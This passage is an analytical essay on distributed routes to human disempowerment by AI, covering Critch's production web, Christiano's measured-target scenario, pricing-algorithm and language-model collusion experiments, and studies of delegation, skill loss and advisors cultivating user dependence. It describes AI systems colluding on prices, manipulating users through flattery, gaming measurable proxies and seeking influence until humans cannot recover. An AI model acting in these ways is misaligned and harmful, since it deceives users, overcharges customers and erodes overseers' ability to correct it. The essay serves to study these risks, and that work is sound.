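Disempowerment by a strong agent may not be permanent either. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI system is capable enough to overpower humans but could still gain from their labour or be threatened by their resistance, so it has a reason to dominate them. If the system keeps improving, humans may become neither useful nor threatening to it. Bales suggests that it might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals are narrow. In that case, humanity would regain the power that the system had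 deliberately taken.

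## How many weakly agentic systems can produce an outcome none of them aims at

The first claim of the distributed route is that systems can jointly produce outcomes nobody aimed at. Two very simple programs can do this on a small scale. Suppose two shops sell the same rare book and each lets a program set its price. One program charges 1.2 times the other shop's price, because its shop has the better reputation. The other charges 0.95 times the first shop's price, to be slightly cheaper. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, so it nearly quadruples in ten rounds and keeps rising until somebody notices. If the second program used 0.8 instead of 0.95, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the price would fall towards zero.

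Neither of these programs is much more agentic than a thermostat. Whether the price rises or falls depends on the product of two numbers, and each program contains only one of them, so nobody could predict the direction by inspecting just one program.

More generally, each system pursues a narrow target and responds to its surroundings. Its actions change the surroundings of the other systems, whose responses then change its surroundings. The outcome depends on how all these responses interact. The locusts in Bales's notes are a simpler case, because the damage they do is roughly the sum of what each one eats.

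Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws two distinctions that help separate such cases from ordinary accidents. The first is between risks from a single system and risks from interactions in which nobody can trace the harm to one agent. The second is between harms that follow directly from their cause and harms that arise in tightly coupled systems even though every component appears to work as intended. For example, a minor disruption could bring down a highly optimised supply chain through feedback that nobody foresaw.

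Systems can also fail together without influencing one another, if they share a flaw. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes a group of identical AI agents that check each other's work. An unusual case can lead all of them to the same wrong answer, which looks like well-founded agreement to a human supervisor. Testing each system separately would reveal the shared flaw only if the tests happened to include a case that triggers it.

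### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this way of thinking to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who gets distracted catches up with the others. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than keeping one person from going to the restaurant with them.

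Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In some settings, the structure of a market (whether it has monopolies or unions, and how it is regulated) explains the outcome better than the decisions of any particular firm.

Critch's main example is a story about an automated economy, the "production web". Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without any outside companies. They replace most of their human workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people many cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and legal cases are hard to bring against companies that make consumers so well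 off. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human existence, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure to produce. He describes this pressure as a control loop that keeps the world on course towards faster production, whichever jobs or institutions change first.

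Critch also gives two explanations of the same extinction. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents destroyed humanity together and none was the primary cause. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control. He considers them compatible, much as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising humans, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

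The identical endings are weaker evidence of robustness than they might seem, because Critch wrote them. They illustrate what a robust process would look like but don't show whether a real economy would behave this way.

The production web also involves a lot of agency. Its companies plan, negotiate and improve their own software. Their true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, and are misaligned with human survival. So the story relies on something like Dung's third premise, which the distributed route was supposed to avoid. If a company's software did what its shareholders wanted, the company might still automate everything and trade with other automated companies, but it is hard to see why it would keep producing while the shareholders ran out of drinking water. In the fastest version of the story, automated organisations run anonymous news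 sites that manipulate the companies they bargain with, and lethal drones encourage national leaders to accept a disarmament deal. These organisations are close to being strong agents, and there are several of them. The story therefore gives much more support to the view that disempowerment doesn't require a *single* powerful agent than to the view that weak agents could be enough.

One could rewrite the scenario with obedient software. Suppose each company's board tells its software to stop asking for approval, because waiting loses business. The software complies, and makes more and more trade-offs that the board would have preferred to avoid. Each board might wish that every company would slow down, but none wants to be the only one. In this version, human decisions to delegate under competitive pressure drive the process, and the software needs no aims of its own.

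Critch's essay also includes a much shorter story that requires hardly any agency. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, humans monitor the detectors but have public orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. Such a detector is little more agentic than a smoke alarm, but people deliberately connected it to weapons that could destroy humanity, and they intended the threat even if they didn't intend the war. The distributed route, by contrast, is supposed to work without anyone doing something so plainly dangerous.

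### Christiano's world of measured targets

Two years before Critch, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a quieter way in which people could lose control. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the result is hard to measure and may take years to appear. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal.

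People will therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want. A police force, for example, might use software that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first, preventing crime may be the best way to do this. But as the software improves, it may become easier to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining. Christiano expects similar changes elsewhere, with companies manipulating customers to raise profits and advisers persuading investors that their money is having an effect when it isn't.

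Each system would also operate in an environment partly shaped by the others, although Christiano says less about this. If a legislature's software used the falsified police figures, the legislature would pass laws to address conditions that didn't exist, and voters who relied on similar sources would have trouble noticing.

For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. As the system became more complicated, correcting it would become too hard for unaided human reasoning and would itself require trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. Christiano thinks the combined effects of millions of systems pursuing simple goals would eventually work against attempts at large-scale reform. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time. Some countries might slow down, but they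 would fall behind economically and militarily.

The early stages of this process require very little agency. A program can learn that longer complaint forms lead to fewer complaints without any model of why. The later stages are harder to explain in this way. Christiano's list of what companies would end up doing includes extortion, theft and the capture of regulators. To get away with extortion for years, a system would have to anticipate investigations and adapt when people changed their methods, which takes long-range planning and a broad understanding of human institutions. Such a system would be at least fairly close to a strong agent, even if its goal were as simple as this quarter's profit. It might also be able to learn from instructions and examples what its owners really wanted, which would make the original problem with measurable targets less severe.

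The second half of Christiano's essay is explicitly about strong agents. Training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. They would behave well as long as that helped them, and stop once humans could no longer recover from a widespread failure. In the comments, he explains that "influence" includes control of the military. By contrast, he thinks the systems in the first half could probably avoid obvious harms such as killing people. The first half is therefore the part relevant to the distributed route, in which people mainly lose their ability to steer society.

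Christiano's explanation of why people couldn't reverse the process also seems to assume more agency. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagines that people have delegated their work to 100 billion automated employees, who together are much more powerful than humans and could stop them from undoing the change. He adds that almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the automated employees as people, would not *want* humans to undo it. Simple programs with narrow targets might well make a change hard to reverse, but they wouldn't want to prevent the reversal.

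### How simple programs learn to keep prices high

Researchers can study interactions of this kind experimentally using pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) placed simple learning programs in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar but not identical products. Economic theory provides two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, neither firm can increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. The higher *monopoly price* maximizes the firms' combined profit.

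Each program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 different situations. For each situation it keeps an estimate of how profitable each of the 15 prices will be in the long run, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After every round, it revises one of them by a rule known as *Q-learning*:

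new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimate for charging price *a* in situation *s*, and π is the profit the program has just earned. The last term is the highest estimate for the new situation *s*′, multiplied by δ, which sets how much later profits count (0.95 in the basic version). The learning rate α determines how much each new experience changes the estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

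The programs can't communicate, and nobody has told them anything about the market or about collusion. The rule shows how they can nevertheless come to hold prices up:

1. At first both programs choose at random. Each one's behaviour is mostly noise to the other.
2. As random choices become rarer, each program reacts to past prices in a more regular way, and these reactions become a stable part of the other's surroundings.
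3. When one program cuts its price, it earns more in that round, which raises the estimate for cutting. But the cut also leads to a new situation, in which the other program has just met a low price. If the other program has learned to respond with a low price of its own, future profits from that situation are poor, and the last term of the rule pulls the estimate for cutting back down.
4. If the later loss is larger than the immediate gain, the estimate for cutting falls below the estimate for staying put. Once this is true of both programs, both prices remain high.

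No theorem guarantees that the learning will end like this, so Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. With two firms, profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In a representative setting the figure was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

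High prices alone might just mean that the programs had failed to learn. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it return to its learned behaviour. The other program responded by cutting its own price, in a typical case from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers gave later profits very little weight, so that the threat of a price war hardly mattered, the programs priced almost competitively.

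Economists call the response to a price cut *punishment*, but the program that carries it out has no concept of a rival that deserves it. It has a table of numbers, and the rival exists in the table only as last round's price. This is close to what Dung calls habitual control. The programs are therefore good evidence that a coordinated outcome requires very little agency in the parts. They are less good as a forecast of real markets, because learning took so long: in the middle of the range of settings, it took about 850,000 rounds on average, which is more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. (Prices began to rise much earlier, and real software can change prices many times a day.)

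### Petrol stations and language-model sellers

Some real-world evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among different language models. Where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had simply made each firm better at setting prices, we would expect a firm that adopted it alone to benefit too, so the pattern fits an effect of interaction much better. But the pattern doesn't show how the programs worked. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms typically keep the details of their pricing software secret, so some programs may have followed fixed rules and others may have learned.

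Language models remove the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first checked that GPT-4 could set prices well when it had a market to itself. They then had two copies compete in a market like Calvano's. Every round, each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

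Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One set repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other stated that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but were considerably higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. The researchers report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

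They also tested whether notes about avoiding price wars helped to keep prices up. They returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Across 3,024 such trials, this raised the average price by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Only 221 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes were about avoiding a price war, so someone who read a sample of the notes could easily have missed them.

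These sellers have more agency than Calvano's programs. They write plans and consider how a competitor will react, so their aims had some part in the high prices. But their owners need not intend to collude. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and it said it would not. Several merchants could ask this question, believe the answer, and use the model in good faith while their customers paid too much.

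Small differences in how people set up the software can completely change the result. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They first tested seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had reached competitive prices. The most striking exception paired two copies of UCB, a program that tries options that might turn out to be good, and the price stayed near the maximum.

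Bichler and colleagues then tested language models in two arrangements. In one, the model saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Two such sellers could keep prices high even in this market. In the other, the model received only a summary of past results. Every 25 rounds it chose a set of probabilities, from which the program drew its prices until the next update. Two of these sellers moved towards competitive prices. In some mixed markets, one seller repeatedly returned to a high price while the other learned to charge a little less, and both made a profit. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't predict prices from the model and the prompt alone. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that the outcome depends on how systems interact, since two sellers each trying to make money can end up with high profits or almost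 none.

Researchers disagree about how stable the high prices would be in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms will use different models, with different information and degrees of patience. An impatient seller has more to gain from a quick price cut, which makes high prices harder to maintain. But Fish and colleagues report that their results held when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agents, and in Calvano's simulations, profits stayed at 71% on the scale even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. The type of difference probably matters, because sellers with unequal costs both still have a reason to avoid a price war, while impatience removes that reason for one of them.

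Sellers may collude more easily if they can talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had ways to communicate besides prices, and used them to collude.

### Do the owners simply win?

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they have anything to do with human disempowerment, because the owners told the software to maximise profit and they receive the profit. Customers lose money to the owners, and power may have moved from some people to others, as in an ordinary cartel, but humans still hold all of it.

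For the high-price cases, this is mostly right. An owner can profit from a high price without having chosen it, as Fish's well-meaning merchant does, but can still lower it by changing a few words in the instructions or switching the software off. By Lazar's test, the owner still has effective control of the program, so the program doesn't hold power of its own.

The same experiments also include cases in which the owners lose. Every owner of Bichler's conventional programs wanted profit, and every program was designed to earn it, but when the programs reach competitive prices, together they reduce profit to almost nothing. No owner chose this outcome, and it seems harmless only because the customers benefit. The mechanism therefore doesn't ensure that the people who set the targets benefit, or even that anyone does. In Critch's production web, as in the version with obedient software, competition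 gradually undermines what each board hoped to achieve, and eventually no customers are left to benefit from the low prices.

This also limits what one can learn from the debate about fragile collusion. Sellers have to hold back to keep prices high, and one impatient seller can spoil the arrangement, whereas a destructive race continues unless nearly everyone holds back. If differences between AI systems make collusion harder, customers benefit, but that gives little reason to expect fewer races. For the same reason, evidence that programs can collude is not evidence that a race would end in disaster.

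The pricing experiments involve losses that not all humans share, and those losses have natural limits. A program that can only choose a price can't buy out its competitor or lobby a regulator, and raising the price above the monopoly level drives away so many customers that profits fall. The evidence supports the first claim for harms such as overcharging, which can happen without a strong agent and without anyone planning it. A lasting loss of influence over civilisation would be different because it would have to extend across many areas of life at once and leave nobody able to correct it. Courts, competition authorities and voters are still outside an overpriced market, and they don't depend on the pricing programs to understand the world. In Christiano's scenario, however, similar software has already taken over much of the work of the police and the legislature.

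## How people hand over decisions without being forced

Software takes over the work of a police force or a legislature only if people give it that work. The second claim of the distributed route is that people will do so, and will thereby hand AI systems the decisions that steer humanity's future. If people delegate willingly, the AI systems don't have to take anything, so they could be as unambitious as Grace's tidying robot. People will plausibly delegate a great deal, but it is harder to show that they will lose influence by doing so, because someone who hands over a task usually expects to get more of what they want.

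### Why economies and governments serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, contains the fullest argument that people would lose influence. It begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is explicit control, as when voters dismiss governments, customers stop buying from a company, or workers go on strike. Another is that these systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

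Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and around 60% of GDP goes to labour, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Coffee is on sale in most towns because coffee drinkers have money, and most of them have money because someone pays for their work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, the coffee drinkers would lose their wages, and unless somebody redistributed the profits, companies would have less reason to sell them anything. Strikes and boycotts would also lose force, because companies could replace strikers and poorer customers would have less spending to withhold.

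States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. Officials and police officers can also refuse an order or bend a rule. Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which get their income largely from oil or similar sources, as examples of governments that can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them.

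When ideologies spread only through human followers, the harm they could do was limited, because an ideology tended to disappear when its followers' communities failed. If AI systems came to produce and pass on most stories and opinions, harmful ideas could keep spreading after the people they harmed were gone.

In each case, replacing people weakens both their explicit control and the system's dependence on them. Repairing the damage in one system can cause damage in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

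The historical evidence is only suggestive. Norway has a large oil income and remains a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Most rich states also look after pensioners who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. But those states still need the labour of the pensioners' children. Nobody has observed a democracy that needs hardly anyone's labour, so nobody knows how long votes would continue to influence the government in one.

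According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process requires no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", only people and institutions that follow their local incentives. But it does require AI that can do nearly everything people do at least as well and more cheaply. A system that replaces a company's managers has to plan months ahead, so it would score well on several of Dung's dimensions of agency even if it did not seek power.

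### How a benefits office could lose control of its decisions

Within a single institution, even an AI system's abilities can stay modest for a long time. In a hypothetical city benefits office, 40 caseworkers decide 2,000 claims a week, or 50 each, with about 45 minutes per claim. The director buys a program that recommends accepting or rejecting each claim, using a formula fitted to past decisions. The caseworkers still read every file, and the program catches some of their mistakes. The program has less agency than a thermostat because it doesn't hold anything at a set level and changes nothing unless a caseworker acts.

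After a year, the caseworkers notice that they agree with almost every recommendation. A manager redesigns the form so that the recommendation takes effect unless a caseworker writes a reason for overruling it. Overruling now takes twenty minutes, while agreeing takes one. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the program also has to explain why, while one who wrongly agrees can blame the program. So caseworkers sensibly begin to overrule it only when it is obviously wrong. The program now settles far more claims than before, though nobody has changed its code.

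Since checking takes little time, the director doesn't replace caseworkers who retire. Eventually eight remain, each with 250 claims and nine minutes per claim, and hardly any have ever decided a claim from the file alone. Few job applicants could do so either, because students who expected a machine to do this work trained for something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment* and expect it across the economy. The director and the students made these decisions, and the program is still the same formula.

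The city uses more agentic AI only when the council wants to change the rules, for example to help people who care for a sick relative. The office no longer employs anyone who can predict how a new rule would work in practice, so the council asks a language model to draft one and estimate its effects. The model has to reason about consequences and plan a procedure, which takes much more than scoring claims does. But it needs no goal beyond finishing the draft, and the councillors still vote on the result.

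The director, the manager and the councillors chose to delegate, but the claimants never delegated anything. Someone with an unusual case could once explain it to a caseworker who had the time and discretion to make an exception, and the office's choices removed that chance. Voluntary delegation by one group can therefore reduce the influence of another group that never agreed to it. Humanity could lose influence in the same way even if most people delegated very little.

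### What people ask a chatbot to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied how people hand over decisions to an AI assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's assistant. A small language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest, from none to severe, on three kinds of potential for disempowerment: the assistant might distort what the user believes, the user might leave moral judgements to it, or the user might leave personal decisions and actions to it. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a single conversation what someone truly values.

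Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

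Sometimes a user's own words indicated that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs of having acted against their own values. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the assistant and regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for moral judgements. They regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. They point out that at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

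The ratings are fairly rough. The more capable model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a severe case as moderate would count as a success.

The assistant needed very little agency to have these effects. Users making personal decisions typically asked what to say or do, received a script and accepted it. They also seemed to like this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average, although ratings were well below average where users had already acted against their values. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single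 cause.

Two of the four researchers behind *Who's in Charge?* also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their study proposes how losses in single conversations could add up to a loss for society. Before AI systems compete with people on their own, people working with AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams with AI win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work will move away from what people value. The study did not test this.

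Sharma and colleagues also note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without such losses in individual conversations. In the benefits office, every caseworker could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, perhaps including a wish to get home on time, and the claimants would still lose influence. Someone who sends a partner a message they regret keeps whatever say they had in how society develops. The rates of such losses, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence by themselves about disempowerment across society. The sample also comes from a consumer website, while companies and governments make most of their decisions elsewhere.

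### What happens to skills

The benefits office became dependent on its program partly because its staff could no longer decide claims without it. The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills in this way comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

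Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but this should have raised the rate, so it can't explain the drop. There may be other differences that the researchers couldn't adjust for. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

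A longer Japanese study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), had different results. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In procedures without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either. A letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the procedures without AI. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the doctors have kept their skill but begun to pursue a target that is easy to measure at the expense of the one that matters, as in Christiano's example of the police.

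Experiments with simpler tasks can isolate the effect of assistance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 191 of 354 people, chosen at random, an AI assistant for fraction problems. The assistant would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". After losing it, they did worse and gave up more often. The researchers took the assistant away within the same session, so some of the effect may reflect surprise or annoyance rather than a lost skill.

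In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave participants logic puzzles and varied how much it cost to ask an AI for help. When help cost less, people asked more often, and those who had asked did worse once it was removed. Because people who struggled from the beginning may have asked more, Wu and colleagues also estimated how each person's underlying ability changed. They found that those who had reasoned more independently improved more. People's results with AI also led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. In the benefits office, a director who looked only at the quality of the decisions would not notice that the caseworkers were losing their skill.

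### A model of growing reliance

People's freedom to ignore advice, which makes an AI system that can only advise seem safe, could shrink over a long relationship. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how. For example, someone finds that an assistant's driving directions are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the person can't work out the route alone.

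In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to this rule:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The advisor can either give a plain helpful answer, for which η is 0, or send a message that cultivates dependence, such as flattery. Its reward is the user's approval. A message that cultivates dependence is slightly less useful, which lowers approval now. But people who rely on the advisor question it less, so approval is higher in later rounds.

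Oberman measures a person's power by how good an outcome they can guarantee whatever the advisor says. Like the neorepublican account of domination, this measure counts what the advisor could do to the person, even if it never does it. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done alone, relying on it more never improves the outcome the person can guarantee and can make it worse.

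A numerical example shows how the length of the relationship matters. Suppose that a cultivating message costs 0.1 in approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, that this adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and that reliance doesn't fade. The advisor values each round at 95% of the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round pays off over the 14 that follow, and the total gain is

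0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This total is less than the 0.1 that the advisor loses by cultivating, so the advisor does best to answer plainly in every round. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, which makes cultivating worthwhile.

A single cultivating message makes very little difference to the person, because it raises reliance to only 1%. The difference becomes large when there is no limit on the number of rounds. By Oberman's formulas, the advisor then does best to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and to answer plainly after that. In the example, the advice directs the person to an easy task instead of a harder one they value, so they end up doing the valued task only about half the time.

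A safety check at launch can't rule this out, because the conversation changes the quantity the check measured. Oberman considers two alternatives: limiting ε from outside, which would also limit how much of the guarantee the person could lose, and wiping the advisor's memory often enough to remove the incentive to cultivate. Neither would undo what the advice had already done to the person's circumstances.

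This advisor has much more agency than the benefits program. It gives weight to distant rewards and builds up reliance to obtain them, which Oberman compares to acquiring resources. An advisor that gave no weight to later rounds would never cultivate reliance, so the result supports worries about patient optimisers more than it supports the distributed route. Training might instil the same habit in a system that doesn't plan, if people gave higher ratings to messages that made them dependent. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit that possibility, but Sharma and colleagues also tested a typical *preference model*, which developers use during training to predict which responses people will like. On their test questions, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering responses.

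Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance, without showing it from data. In the model, the person's goals stay fixed, and the person either obeys the advice or ignores it. Real people often do something in between. They might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. The model also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which would reduce what people could achieve alone even if the advisor had no incentive to make them dependent. For the distributed route, this loss of skill matters more than the process in the model, because it requires no agency in the AI.

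### When delegation adds to a person's power

Delegation often gives people more of what Bales calls power-to. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Patients benefit even if their doctors could not do as well alone, as long as the AI is available when they need it. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, so they can still go where they want.

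People can also take a task back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation does not disempower people if they keep effective rights to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Zhou's own hospital had all of these. In a three-month trial of an adenoma detector, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the unit stopped using it. Stopping was easy because the doctors had used the system only briefly and someone had measured whether it helped. In the benefits office, the program has been in use for years, and nobody has compared its decisions with those of a caseworker working alone.

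Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, which can slow or reverse a trend. For example, a newspaper might report on a disabled man whose claim the program wrongly rejected, and the council might bring back the caseworkers. The criticism is fair to the story about the benefits office, in which nobody complains, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They argue that it may fail, for instance because companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they don't estimate how much resistance would be enough, so they don't show that people would keep delegating once the harms became visible.

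### What adoption figures leave out

Delegation sometimes increases people's power and sometimes reduces it, so you can't tell which is happening from figures on how much people use AI. Suppose the caseworkers in each of two offices accept 98% of their program's recommendations. In the first office, they are still deciding cases, because they read every file and disagree with the program 2% of the time. In the second, they no longer are, because they click "accept" unless a recommendation looks absurd.

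Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to track human influence. Economists could measure the share of GDP that comes from AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Others could measure how much popular culture people still create and how complex laws have become, which is a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. But all of these measures could change without any loss of human influence. A company whose AI systems made 90% of its decisions might be doing exactly what its owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call it an open question how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

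The city council would learn more by changing something and seeing what happens. It could plant some faulty recommendations among the real ones and count how many the caseworkers catch. It could switch the program off for a week, as the researchers did with the assistant in the fraction experiment. It could also adopt a slightly different policy and check whether the decisions on claims change accordingly. This last test would come closest to measuring influence, because people have influence over an outcome only if a different choice by them would have changed it. An office can run such tests, but nobody can switch off a whole civilisation's AI systems for a week to see how people manage.

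### Authority without the ability to use it

Defenders of the distributed route can reply that people may keep the right to take decisions back long after they have lost the ability to do so. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies this idea to governments around 2049, after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In Sahoo's account, whenever an institution bypasses human judgement because people are too slow, it loses some of the expertise it would need to contest the next decision. Analysts who could have foreseen long-term problems leave, or spend their time on the latest crisis. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than the institution is willing to pay. People still vote and pass budgets, but the important decisions come from systems they can't evaluate.

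In Sahoo's simulations, procedures for contesting AI decisions only delay this outcome, which takes 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. These numbers depend entirely on the simulations' equations, which describe institutions that don't exist yet. The simulations illustrate how the process might work but are not evidence that it will happen.

The benefits office illustrates the same reply with much simpler AI. The council can still legally overrule the program, but to do that well, councillors have to know which decisions are wrong, and the eight remaining caseworkers can't tell them. The council could pay for an independent review, but if the reviewers needed another AI system to get through 2,000 files a week, the councillors would have to trust that system instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty when people try to review the decisions of AI-run governments. The council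 could also train new caseworkers, which would be slow and expensive, but nothing in the story rules that out, so the office has not lost its influence permanently.

The studies of skill loss support only the early part of this reply. Even if the Polish doctors became less skilled, they still found adenomas in more than a fifth of the procedures they did without AI. No study has followed an institution until nobody in it could do the work unaided.

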